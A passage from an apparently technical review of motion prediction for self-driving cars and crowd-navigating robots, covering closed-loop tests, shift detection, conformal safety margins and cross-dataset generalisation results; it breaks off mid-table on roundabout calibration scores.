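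The stable prediction has an average squared error of 0.19, which is not the lowest possible. If the predictor always gave a 100% chance that the driver would go first, the car would wait every time, 90% of drivers would go first, and the error would fall to 0.10. The error is therefore lowest when the car never takes its turn. Drivers become more predictable because the car no longer competes with them, so the predictor reduces its error by steering their behaviour.

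A supporter of broad data can reply that the predictor should take the car's own action as an input and learn $P(y \mid x, a)$. Human drivers in the recordings sometimes waited and sometimes went, so a large enough dataset contains responses to both. This probably works for some immediate reactions. However, drivers tend to go when the other driver has already begun to slow down, so the recordings mix the effect of going with the reasons for it. The recordings also don't show how people adapt over months. The basic theory leaves this out too, because it assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, however long it has been in use.

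### Testing predictors by how the car drives

If interaction matters this much, a predictor's accuracy on recordings should be a poor guide to how well a car drives with it. Tran, Wu and colleagues tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using SUMMIT, a simulator in which pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles respond to one another and to the car. They trained predictors on about 60,000 scenes collected from the simulator. Eight predictors then each guided a car through 50 scenes in the same simulator, so the simulated people followed the same rules in training and testing.

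The team used two planners. RVO chooses a velocity that avoids the predicted paths and ignores uncertainty. DESPOT weighs many possible futures and accounts for how others may react to the car. The score for driving quality combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of someone.

Average displacement error on the recorded scenes did not correlate significantly with driving quality under the RVO planner. Under the DESPOT planner, larger errors tended to accompany better driving. Error measured while the car was driving was a much better guide to driving quality under both planners. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the *dynamics gap*, the difference between recorded traffic and traffic around a car that acts on its predictions. They calculate that the gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving quality under RVO and 70.3% under DESPOT.

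By the same measure, counting the best of several predictions instead of a single one removed 70% of the mismatch under RVO, so the two explanations must overlap and these percentages are not shares of a whole. The correlations rest on only eight predictors, and the direction of cause is uncertain because a car that drives smoothly may make its neighbours easier to predict.

Computing time mattered too. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, the constant-velocity rule scored 0.753 and LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.637. When the simulator ran at a thirtieth of real speed, the constant-velocity rule scored 0.761 and LaneGCN scored 0.742.

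In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer predictors and real traffic. They trained the predictors on four datasets together and tested them in the nuPlan simulator, in 50 scenes where the car's path conflicted with another road user's. One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable future of each road user. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which prepares different plans for different predicted futures but keeps their first moments identical, so the car can delay committing to one until it is clearer what the others are doing. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and any scene with a collision that is the car's fault scores 0.

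| Predictor | Best-of-six error on recordings (m) | Driving score, single-future planner | Driving score, contingency planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
| Simple extrapolation (six forecasts) | 2.23 | – | 0.748 | 4% |

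MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and ranked only fifth among the learned predictors for accuracy, but the car drove best with it. Its lead is less certain than it appears in the table, because each scene is 2% of the test and the collision rates of MTR and MTR-Mini differ by three scenes. The planner had a clearer effect, since the contingency planner improved the score with every predictor, while the single-future planner collided in 12% of scenes even with perfect foresight. With the contingency planner, driving got worse only when the prediction error exceeded about 1.3 metres, so predictions still need to be reasonably accurate.

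Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the single-future planner did badly with AutoBot, whose forecasts jumped between futures from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between the consistency of forecasts over time and driving quality. The two teams used different planners, which may explain the disagreement.

The other road users in *Closing the Loop* replayed recordings and did not react to the car, but prediction accuracy was still a poor guide to how well the car drove. Some of this mismatch must therefore come from how the planner uses the predictions rather than from people reacting to the car.

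In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to score forecasts. They ran a Frenet-type planner, which plans relative to the centre line of the road, in a closed-loop benchmark built from 9,059 nuScenes scenes. The three learned predictors had been trained on Waymo data. Average displacement error (ADE), with its sign reversed so that higher means more accurate, had a correlation of −0.34 to −0.40 with driving quality, so more accurate forecasts tended to go with worse driving.

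Speed may partly explain this. On a fast, open road, prediction errors measured in metres are large but the car makes good progress, and larger errors did go with more efficient driving in this test. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the collision measure. The wrong sign may therefore reflect differences between scenes more than any advantage of a less accurate predictor.

The replacement score weighs accuracy against the spread of the predictions:

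$$\text{Score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} + (1 - P_c)\cdot(-\mathrm{ADE})$$

$P_c$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, for example because several cars are about to meet at a junction. GAD measures the area over which the predictions spread. The score rewards a predictor for covering many possible manoeuvres in a critical scene and for accuracy on a quiet motorway. Its correlation with driving quality was 0.18 to 0.27. The sign is right, but Da and colleagues call the correlation only moderate, and the score explains no more than about 7% of the variation. GAD also doesn't measure whether the predicted futures are plausible, so a predictor could raise it by scattering its forecasts at random.

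### Whether simulated people respond realistically

The value of a closed-loop test depends on how realistically its simulated road users behave. Simulators usually replay recordings or move road users by fixed rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. A simulated driver following such a rule will not learn over several weeks that one kind of car always gives way, or edge forward to see whether it will. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the road users in their simulator and real ones.

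As with simulated training data, the designers of a closed-loop simulation have to specify how people behave, which is what the test is meant to find out. If they make the simulated drivers too considerate, a timid car and an assertive one will both look safe. Closed-loop simulation is useful for showing that a planner fails when people respond in a given way, but finding out whether they do respond that way requires observing them on real streets.

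### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

On this view, cars should be designed to allow for some wrong predictions, because no test can cover every response. The contingency planner is one example. Another is *shift detection*, which is meant to flag scenes that differ from those the predictor was trained on, so that the car can slow down or keep a greater distance.

The difficulty is that a car can't measure the error of a forecast until the future has arrived. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get round this by predicting something that has already happened. Their method splits the observed path of a road user into two halves and predicts the second from the first. It uses the existing predictor's first stage unchanged and trains only a new output stage, so the car's ordinary forecasts stay the same. Comparing the predicted second half with the real one gives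 a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$. The warning score is the length of its gradient with respect to $h$, the numbers that enter the network's last layer:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

A large score means that small changes in the network's internal summary of the scene would have greatly changed the loss. Large scores should be more common in unfamiliar scenes.

De Vita and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On Shifts, a driving dataset whose test scenes include new cities and new weather, the method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the size of the loss instead of its gradient gave 51%. On the first Argoverse dataset, the team removed certain movements from the training data and tested whether the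 method recognised them as new. It reached 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds.

The Argoverse results are less dependable than they look. Unfamiliar scenes in Argoverse often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on, and results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after so much data was removed. A car that treated only high scores as a warning would miss many of these scenes.

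The method did best in a simple driving simulator, where it had to predict a collision one second in advance. Its AUROC at junctions was 96.1%, against 67.9% for the best alternative. But half of the test episodes ended in a collision, whereas dangerous moments on the road are rare. If one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, a detector that caught 90% of dangerous moments and raised a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones would be right in only about one alarm in 1,100. A car that braked at every alarm would brake so often that the drivers behind it would soon change how they drove.

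Concept shifts, such as the one between the two towns with different manners at crossings, are also hard to detect. A car's approach may look normal, and a detector that relies on the observed path will then miss the shift.

### Error bounds that depend on the plan

A planner also needs an estimate of how far off a forecast could be. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a safety margin around each forecast. Suppose a robot has predicted the positions of 99 pedestrians and measured the error each time. It sorts the errors and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If the next pedestrian is like the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

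In general, with $n$ past errors and an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, the radius $r$ is the $k$-th smallest error:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P\bigl(\lVert y - \hat y \rVert \le r\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The planner then stays at least this far from each predicted position, in addition to the space the bodies take up. The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a worse predictor gets a larger radius. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the margin could fail almost every time a pedestrian turns back for a dropped bag and still hold 90% of the time overall.

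The ranking argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) assumes that the calibration data come from the same distribution as the people the robot will meet, and calls the availability of such data "not restrictive in practice". Moving the robot to a new city can break this assumption, as can changing its plan on the same street. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Errors recorded with the slow car don't set a valid margin for a car that accelerates. The paper calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because the plan depends on the margin, the margin depends on how people behave, and people's behaviour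 depends on the plan.

Their solution is to widen the margin whenever the plan changes. Let $q_j$ be the radius calibrated on people's responses to the current plan $\pi_j$. The radius for the next plan is

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on how much people's paths can change for a given change in the plan. The car starts with a very wide margin, observes the responses, and narrows the margin a little at a time. As with retraining, the process is certain to settle only if people's responses to the plan, and the plan's response to the margin, are weak enough.

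Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The margin around the predicted path was meant to contain the pedestrian's actual path 90% of the time. Two methods that kept their original calibration had a margin with a radius of about 0.54 metres, which contained almost none of the paths. The adjusted method settled at 0.78 metres and met the target. Paths outside the margin didn't necessarily lead to collisions, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

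In a second test, all the drones had learned to avoid one another, and no method led to a collision. This illustrates how a faulty margin can go unnoticed when the other drones also avoid collisions. The method also needs a value for $\beta$. Developers can estimate it by watching how people react, but an estimate from patient pedestrians would be too low for impulsive ones, and the guarantee would again fail in the kind of setting where it is most useful.

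Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, recalibrate the robot's safety margins while it moves. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would react, sets the margins from the prediction errors in that simulation and plans again. In simulated crowds of ten, the margins contained each person's path over the next 1.25 seconds 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. Ignoring the robot's influence therefore reduced coverage, but coverage stayed above the 75% that the theory guarantees in this setting. However, the people in the robot's internal simulation followed the same avoidance rule as the people in the test. Huang and colleagues expect tests with real people to be harder and leave them to later work.

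### When every path is blocked

A margin for one person at one moment is much easier to guarantee than a safe journey through a crowd. Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of keeping clear of all $N$ people over $T$ time steps is at least $1 - \alpha N T$, where $\alpha$ is the failure rate for one person at one step. With their failure rate of 0.05, ten people and five steps, this bound is $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, which guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee would need a failure rate of 0.002, so the planner would need a margin large enough to cover all but one in 500 errors.

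Margins that wide soon fill the available space. The robot and the people in these simulations each have a radius of 0.4 metres, so with a margin of $r$ metres, the robot can pass between two people only if their centres are at least $1.6 + 2r$ metres apart. That distance is 1.8 metres for a margin of 0.1 metres and 2.6 metres for a margin of 0.5 metres, and a busy station may have no gap that wide. This is the *freezing robot problem*, in which the cautious forecasts for nearby people together block every path (*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, 2018).

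Huang and colleagues saw milder forms of this. When the robot replanned at every step, the method with the highest coverage (96%) took 13.0 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 11.3 seconds for Huang's method. Their planner also sometimes found no acceptable path and reverted to an earlier plan. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot follows that plan for too long.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost* cites earlier arguments that a robot could freeze even with exact predictions of each person's path. In a dense crowd, the paths people would take if the robot weren't there may leave no room for it. A person gets through because others shift half a step, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for this.

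The alternative is to predict the robot and the crowd together. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ the paths of the people, and $z$ what the robot has observed. An *interacting Gaussian process* starts with a separate forecast for each and multiplies them by a term $\psi$, which is close to zero when any two paths come too close:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

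The robot looks for a probable combination of its own path and the paths of people nearby, then follows its own. This can make going between two people a good plan if each would need to move only slightly.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended this approach to people with several possible goals and made 488 runs in dense human crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman concludes from this line of work that a model of cooperation is critical for moving through such crowds safely and efficiently. This evidence is older than the simulator studies, but it comes from real people who could respond to the robot in their own way.

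A robot that models cooperation must still generalise, because it has to predict how readily people will make room. It freezes if it expects too little cooperation and pushes into people who don't intend to move if it expects too much. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) addresses this by inferring how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusting how far ahead the robot plans.

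Assuming that everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions equally isn't enough either. In the simulations of Huang and colleagues, a robot that followed the same avoidance rule as the people around it took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, while the planners that used forecasts took 11 to 13, even though those people were certain to cooperate. In a real crowd, the robot has to start moving before it has seen how much room people will give it, and its first movements affect how much they give.

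## How much accuracy is lost, and which changes cost most

The four views imply different results in unfamiliar settings. If broad data is enough, a predictor should lose little accuracy where its training data contain the parts of the new situation, and a little local data should recover most of the remaining loss. If predictors rely on shortcuts, they should lose more accuracy than a crude model that has no map or neighbour data from which to learn them. If built-in assumptions about motion help, models that have them should stay accurate where purely learned ones fail. The view that prediction can't be separated from interaction is harder to test, because nearly all measurements of lost accuracy use recordings, and recorded people can't respond to the system being tested.

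Researchers measure the loss in two ways that are easy to confuse. Write $E(A \to B)$ for the error of a predictor trained on scenes $A$ and tested on scenes $B$. Some studies compare it with $E(A \to A)$, the same predictor's error on familiar scenes. Others compare it with $E(B \to B)$, the error of a predictor trained on $B$. The two comparisons are related by

$$E(A \to B) - E(A \to A) = \bigl[E(A \to B) - E(B \to B)\bigr] + \bigl[E(B \to B) - E(A \to A)\bigr]$$

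The first bracket on the right-hand side is the error added by never having trained on such scenes, and the second is the error added because the scenes themselves are harder. Suppose a predictor is off by 1 metre in the kind of scene it was trained on and by 3 metres at a roundabout, where a predictor trained on roundabouts is off by 2 metres. Of the 2-metre increase, 1 metre comes from unfamiliarity and 1 metre from the roundabout being harder to predict.

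### One dataset divided four ways

Navarro and colleagues built the ControlledShifts benchmark by dividing the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenes in four ways, each with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The first division was random. For the second, they counted the road users in each scene whom the CausalAgents labellers had judged irrelevant, held out the scenes with the most, and deleted those road users from the test scenes. The third held out the scenes with the highest safety scores, where several paths tend to cross the car's, and the fourth held out the scenes with the most distinctive road layouts.

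They trained four established predictors on each division, along with a small baseline network that receives only the past movement of the road user it is predicting. The table shows the final error on the test scenes and, in brackets, the change from the validation scenes, which resemble the training scenes (minFDE in metres, lower is better):

| Predictor | Random split | Irrelevant road users deleted | Safety-critical scenes | Unusual roads |
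|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no map or neighbours) | 10.69 (+1%) | 12.76 (+12%) | 11.29 (+3%) | 7.68 (−5%) |
| AutoBot | 2.50 (−1%) | 3.34 (+27%) | 3.35 (+21%) | 3.46 (+37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 (+1%) | 5.45 (+23%) | 4.14 (+8%) | 4.56 (+17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.33 (+1%) | 2.94 (+21%) | 2.36 (+11%) | 2.93 (+8%) |
| MTR | 3.32 (+0%) | 3.93 (+21%) | 3.52 (+11%) | 3.49 (+8%) |
| Mean change, including baseline | +0.6% | +21% | +11% | +13% |

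These results compare $E(A \to B)$ with $E(A \to A)$, so they combine the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. The baseline receives no information about other road users, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts, but its error still rose by 12%. The held-out paths are therefore probably harder to predict, and this may explain roughly half of the learned predictors' loss of accuracy in these scenes. The cause of the other half is unclear, as it was in the original CausalAgents test, because deleting road users also left the scenes unusually empty.

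In all three shifted divisions, the learned predictors' error rose by a larger percentage than the baseline's, as we would expect on the shortcut view. But a percentage understates the loss for a predictor whose error was already large. With the irrelevant road users deleted, the baseline's error rose by 12%, or 1.39 metres, while Wayformer's rose by 21%, or only 0.52 metres. On the unusual roads, Wayformer was off by 2.9 metres and the baseline by 7.7. Most of what the learned predictors had taken from the map and the neighbouring road users was still useful.

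Navarro and colleagues deal with this problem by giving each predictor separate scores for quality and stability. For an error measure $m$, they divide a reference model's error by the predictor's error, on familiar scenes and on new ones, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios:

$$\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m^{\text{pred}}_{\text{familiar}}} \cdot \frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{new}}}{m^{\text{pred}}_{\text{new}}}}$$

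The quality score compares a predictor's errors with the baseline's. Wayformer's final errors in the unusual-roads division give $\sqrt{(8.04/2.72)(7.68/2.93)} \approx 2.8$, so it was about 2.8 times as accurate as the baseline. The stability score compares a predictor's errors with those of the same type of predictor trained and tested on the random split. The full scores average such ratios over five error measures. Wayformer came first for quality, while the baseline was the most stable, mainly because its accuracy was already so low.

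One of the five measures is the collision rate, the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path. In the safety-critical scenes it rose by 26% on average, from 4.9% to 6.0%, although the final error rose less there than in the other two shifts. The baseline's rate rose by 8%. SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR had higher collision rates than the baseline, at 6.6% to 7.8% against 5.3%. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of large predictors doesn't bring a matching gain in safety. The comparison is a little unfair, since a baseline forecast that is 11 metres off may end up where there are no other road users. Still, the result supports one criticism from the interaction view, that measuring error by distance can leave out what matters most to a driver.

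### Simple roads and bent roads

The unusual roads in ControlledShifts give the benchmark's clearest evidence that unfamiliarity alone reduces accuracy. The baseline did 5% better on them than on its validation scenes, so the movements were probably easier to predict, yet all four learned predictors did worse. These roads, which were held out of training, were also simpler. Most were long, straight corridors with few crossings, while the training scenes included dense junctions and car parks. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the predictors struggled to tell when vehicles would brake or accelerate. Nobody has run the opposite test on this benchmark, training on simple corridors and testing at complex junctions, but accuracy would probably fall much further. The earlier experiment in Stuttgart and Sunnyvale had that pattern, as the predictor trained mostly on motorways did badly in the more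 varied place.

Several years earlier, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, found much more dramatic failures on roads that they had made harder. They took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset and bent the road ahead of the car into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples, moving the vehicles along with the lanes. To keep the bends drivable, they limited the car to the speed at which its tyres would still grip on a curve of radius $R$:

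$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set at 0.7. A curve with a radius of 20 metres then allows speeds up to about 42 kilometres per hour. For each scene, a search tried different bends and kept the one that put the largest part of the predictor's forecast off the road.

On the original scenes, the paths predicted by three leading predictors of the time left the road in 1% or 2% of cases. On the altered scenes, they left it in 63%, 66% and 82%. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane kept its predictions on the road in practically every scene. The search looked for the worst bend, so these rates don't show how often a predictor would fail on ordinary roads in a new city. The bends were still plausible. Bahari and colleagues searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar places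 and found real roads where one of the predictors, LaneGCN, made the same mistake.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the predictors relied on a car's past movement more than on the map. If they are right, the predictors learned a shortcut. In most training scenes, a car that is about to turn has already begun to slow down or change direction, so a network can predict well without using the map much. In the altered scenes, the road bends only after the observed part of the path, so that clue is missing. Further training on a mixture of original and altered scenes cut LaneGCN's failure rate on the altered scenes from 66% to 46% without reducing its accuracy on the original ones.

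The lane-following rule's perfect score suggests that built-in structure helps, at least for the narrow task of staying on the road. *Stay on Track* (2023) applied this idea to learned models by giving them coordinates measured along and across a lane instead of ordinary map coordinates. These models adapted well to altered scenes where models using map coordinates failed. Most of the remaining errors arose when the program assigned a vehicle to the wrong lane or missed a lane, for instance just after a fork. The predicted paths could also leave the assigned lane, so the new coordinates didn't force them to follow it.

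### New combinations of familiar contexts

Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, tested whether a predictor can handle new combinations of contexts from its training data. They gave each of about 500,000 road users from the Waymo data two labels. The *ego context* summarises the road user's own situation, such as speed, lane and distance to a stop sign. The *social context* summarises the others nearby, including where they are and how soon their paths would meet. For each kind of road user, a clustering program sorted the summaries into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, giving 121 possible pairs. The summaries used only the observed part of each recording, so the labels contained no information about the future.

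Stoler and colleagues then held out the contexts that were hardest for a Kalman filter, a standard method that extrapolates from recent movement. In one version of the test, they put half of each held-out context's pairings back into training, so the predictor had trained on both contexts in every test case but never on the two together. In the other version, at least one of the two contexts never appeared in training.

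With a small version of MTR, the final error rose by 8% on new pairs (from 4.63 to 4.99 metres) and by 19% on entirely new contexts (from 4.33 to 5.15 metres). The average error over the whole path was almost unchanged for new pairs and rose by 8% for new contexts. Both test sets were about 20% harder than their validation sets by the Kalman measure, and the scores weighted easy and difficult cases equally. Stoler and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the 8% and 19% increases in final error to the kind of novelty.

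The gap looks smaller in metres, because the errors on the two test sets differed by only 16 centimetres. Much of the difference between the percentages arises because the two predictors had different errors on familiar scenes. The predictor tested on new contexts had the lower error there, probably because removing whole contexts had left it with easier ones. Measured against the other predictor's 4.63 metres, its loss would have been 11%. The two tests contain different road users, so this calculation isn't exact either, but it suggests that 8% and 19% overstate the contrast.

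The small loss on new pairs still supports the broad-data view, since it suggests that a training set may not need every pairing of junction and traffic as long as each junction and traffic type appears somewhere in it. The first networks tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark did far worse with new combinations, often no better than chance. But they had to infer what an agent wanted, whereas a driving predictor can get quite close to the right path by extrapolating movement.

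Stoler and colleagues also tried building in the assumption that situations have parts. They added one component that combines small specialised modules according to the two contexts, and another that estimates how difficult the case is. Together, these reduced the final error from 4.99 to 4.84 metres on new pairs and from 5.15 to 5.01 metres on new contexts. The gains are modest, but the additions were small, with fewer than 100,000 parameters in a network of 2.5 million.

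### From American streets to German roundabouts

Neither ControlledShifts nor LongComp trained a second predictor on the held-out kind of scene, so they can't measure $E(B \to B)$. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, did measure it, and for a much bigger change. They trained four predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on rounD, the drone recordings of German roundabouts. They chose moments at which a driver could enter ahead of a car already on the roundabout or wait for it to pass. They then compared the results with those of the same four designs trained on other rounD recordings, and with versions that had trained on Argoverse 2 and received brief further training, or *fine-tuning*, on rounD (minADE in metres, lower is better):

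| Predictor | Trained on Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then fine-tuned on rounD | Trained on rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

Without local training, the networks' errors were 1.8 to 3.0 times as large as those of the local predictors, but the networks were still good at ranking which drivers would enter first. Wayformer's final error was 1.37 metres on Argoverse 2's own test scenes. On the roundabouts, it was 8.07 metres after training on Argoverse 2 and 2.98 metres after training on rounD. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 5.1 of the 6.7 extra metres, and harder scenes or the smaller amount of local data account for the other 1.6. By the measure ControlledShifts uses, Wayformer's final error rose almost sixfold, compared with increases of 8% to 21% when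 Navarro and colleagues divided the Waymo data.

The local predictors had an advantage because they had almost certainly trained on the same roundabouts they were tested on. The rounD dataset covers only three roundabouts, and Schumann and colleagues chose the test recordings at random. A predictor trained at other German roundabouts would be a fairer comparison, and would probably have a larger error.

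Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss with a twentieth of the training passes that the local predictors needed. It removed about 85% of the difference between FJMP and its local version, and more than 90% for ADAPT and AutoBot, while Wayformer ended up slightly better than its local version. This supports the more modest form of the broad-data view, that wide training, here on American streets, makes a new place quick to learn. All four predictors did badly until they had some local data, so the results don't support the stronger claim that wide training makes such data unnecessary.

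A smaller experiment in South Korea had a similar outcome. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *COTTA*, took a version of QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on vehicles recorded in Daejeon and Sejong. Retraining the whole network on Korean data cut its average error from 0.767 metres to 0.205. Retraining only the decoder, which turns the network's summary of a scene into forecasts, cut it to 0.182. The part left unchanged, which produces the summary, had evidently learned something just as useful in Korea.

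But it is hard to tell how much of the original error was due to Korean roads or drivers, because the Korean recordings provide only two seconds of past movement and QCNet had trained with five. Park and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the Korean data. Its average error was 0.540 metres, lower than the unmodified American model's, but its final error was 2.720 metres, almost twice the American model's. These results are odd, and the run may have gone badly, so the headline improvement of 66% over training from scratch is not a reliable measure of what the American data contributed.

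### Why another dataset costs so much more

Switching datasets changes the equipment and the file format as well as the scenes. Yao lists some differences between Argoverse 2 and Waymo. Argoverse 2's maps describe a straight piece of lane by its two end points, while Waymo's have points all along it. Argoverse 2 requires predictions about one road user per scene, who must be visible throughout, while Waymo requires them for up to eight, who may disappear from view. Yao also estimates that the measured distance to a vehicle 20 metres away is typically off by about 6 centimetres in Argoverse 2 and 3 centimetres in Waymo. In the first Argoverse dataset, nearly 23% of tracks had irregular timing, and some that were supposed to last five seconds covered as much as 25.

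A network trained on one dataset can adapt to all of these peculiarities, and testing on the same dataset will never reveal this because the test scenes share them. The change from Argoverse 2 to rounD was even larger. rounD was recorded from a drone instead of a car, uses a different map, and contains only roundabouts, which are rare in Argoverse 2. German drivers may also enter roundabouts more or less boldly than American drivers, but this is only one of several differences.

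Some predictors are very sensitive to small changes in their input. Schumann and colleagues slightly altered the observed paths in rounD to mislead the predictors. With shifts of at most 25 centimetres, the average error of the locally trained Wayformer rose from 1.4 metres to about 10. Allowing shifts of up to a metre barely increased the error further, and alterations designed to mislead a different predictor raised it just as much. The cause may therefore be something that all the altered paths share, such as the smoothing that was part of the procedure. ADAPT was much less sensitive. Schumann and colleagues see the result mainly as a security risk, but it also suggests that a predictor's error could change greatly if the same driving data were processed slightly differently in another dataset.

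Giving the datasets a common format removes only part of the problem. In tests by Yao and colleagues, predictors trained on Waymo still did badly on Argoverse 2 when the formats matched, although the polynomial model lost almost no accuracy in the other direction. If incompatible formats were the main cause, we would expect a substantial loss both ways.

A new city can also raise error substantially within a single dataset. In the UniTraj team's nuPlan experiment, AutoBot's error in Pittsburgh was about 1.7 times as high when it was trained in Boston instead of Pittsburgh, and about twice as high when it was trained in Singapore. These increases are close to the lower end of the range for the German roundabouts. ControlledShifts didn't hold out any city, so a predictor could learn how people drive in San Francisco or Phoenix from the remaining scenes. This probably explains a good deal of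 the gap. It also fits the broad-data view, as does Westny and colleagues' finding that coverage is a good guide to transfer between datasets.

None of these experiments separates the effect of unfamiliar roads from that of unfamiliar driving habits. If a predictor were trained on drone recordings of American roundabouts and tested on German ones, the road type and camera viewpoint would stay the same, so most of any remaining loss in accuracy could be attributed to differences in how people drive.

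### Differences between training runs

Navarro and colleagues argue that any difference must come from the shift because they trained each predictor once per division, but chance in training could also cause a difference. The 0.6% change under the random split shows only that the same trained network scores similarly on two random samples of scenes, not how much a second network, trained on the same scenes from a different random start, would differ from the first.

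Schumann and colleagues divided Argoverse 2 into nine parts and trained each design nine times, each time with a new random start and a different part held out for testing. AutoBot's results varied widely between runs, while Wayformer's varied little. FJMP had looked better than Wayformer at predicting several road users jointly on the official test set, but across the nine runs it could do better or worse. They conclude that small differences between predictors are often not statistically significant.

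ControlledShifts contains hints of the same problem. On the familiar validation scenes, Wayformer's final error was 18% higher in the unusual-roads division than under the random split, while SceneTransformer's was 9% lower. Both models had the same scenes, so a change in difficulty can't easily explain why one error rose and the other fell. Wayformer's 18% increase is also more than twice the loss that the benchmark attributes to the unusual roads. AutoBot's results are also doubtful. The gap between its Brier-minFDE and its minFDE is always about 0.69, which is what equal probabilities on all six candidates would produce, so it seems to have learned nothing about which future was most likely. It also had by far the largest loss on unusual roads, and excluding it lowers the learned predictors' average loss there from 17% to 11%.

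The benchmark's averages of 11% for safety-critical scenes and 13% for unusual roads therefore don't establish which change is worse. Wayformer and MTR lost more in the safety-critical scenes, and AutoBot and SceneTransformer lost more on the unusual roads. The loss at the German roundabouts is much harder to attribute to chance. Schumann and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once for that comparison too, but the errors of all four designs were at least 1.8 times those of their local versions. This includes Wayformer, whose results had varied least.

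## Whether the intention is read correctly when the path is not

A forecast can be several metres off and still correctly predict which car will enter a roundabout first, which is what a driver most needs to know. At 30 kilometres per hour a car covers 8 metres in about a second, so a predictor that has the correct car entering first, but a second late, will score badly on every distance measure. Wayformer, trained on American streets, had a final error of about 8 metres on the German roundabouts. If the predictors mostly had the order of the cars right, the lost accuracy would be less worrying than the error in metres suggests.

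### Yielding or going first at a roundabout

Schumann and colleagues could check this because the driver in each of their roundabout scenes either enters ahead of another car or yields to it. Their software determines which of the two happens in the predicted paths and compares that with what the driver did.

They used two scores. The AUC is the AUROC of the shift detectors under another name, applied here to pairs of one driver who entered first and one who yielded. It is the share of pairs in which the predictor gave the first driver the higher chance of entering, so guessing gives 0.5. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on calibration. It sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that came true:

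$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a predictor is 60% confident in a hundred outcomes and 95 of them happen, the gap for that group is 0.35.

| Predictor | AUC, trained on Argoverse 2 | AUC, trained on rounD | ECE, trained on Argoverse 2 | ECE, trained on rounD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.420 | 0.419 |
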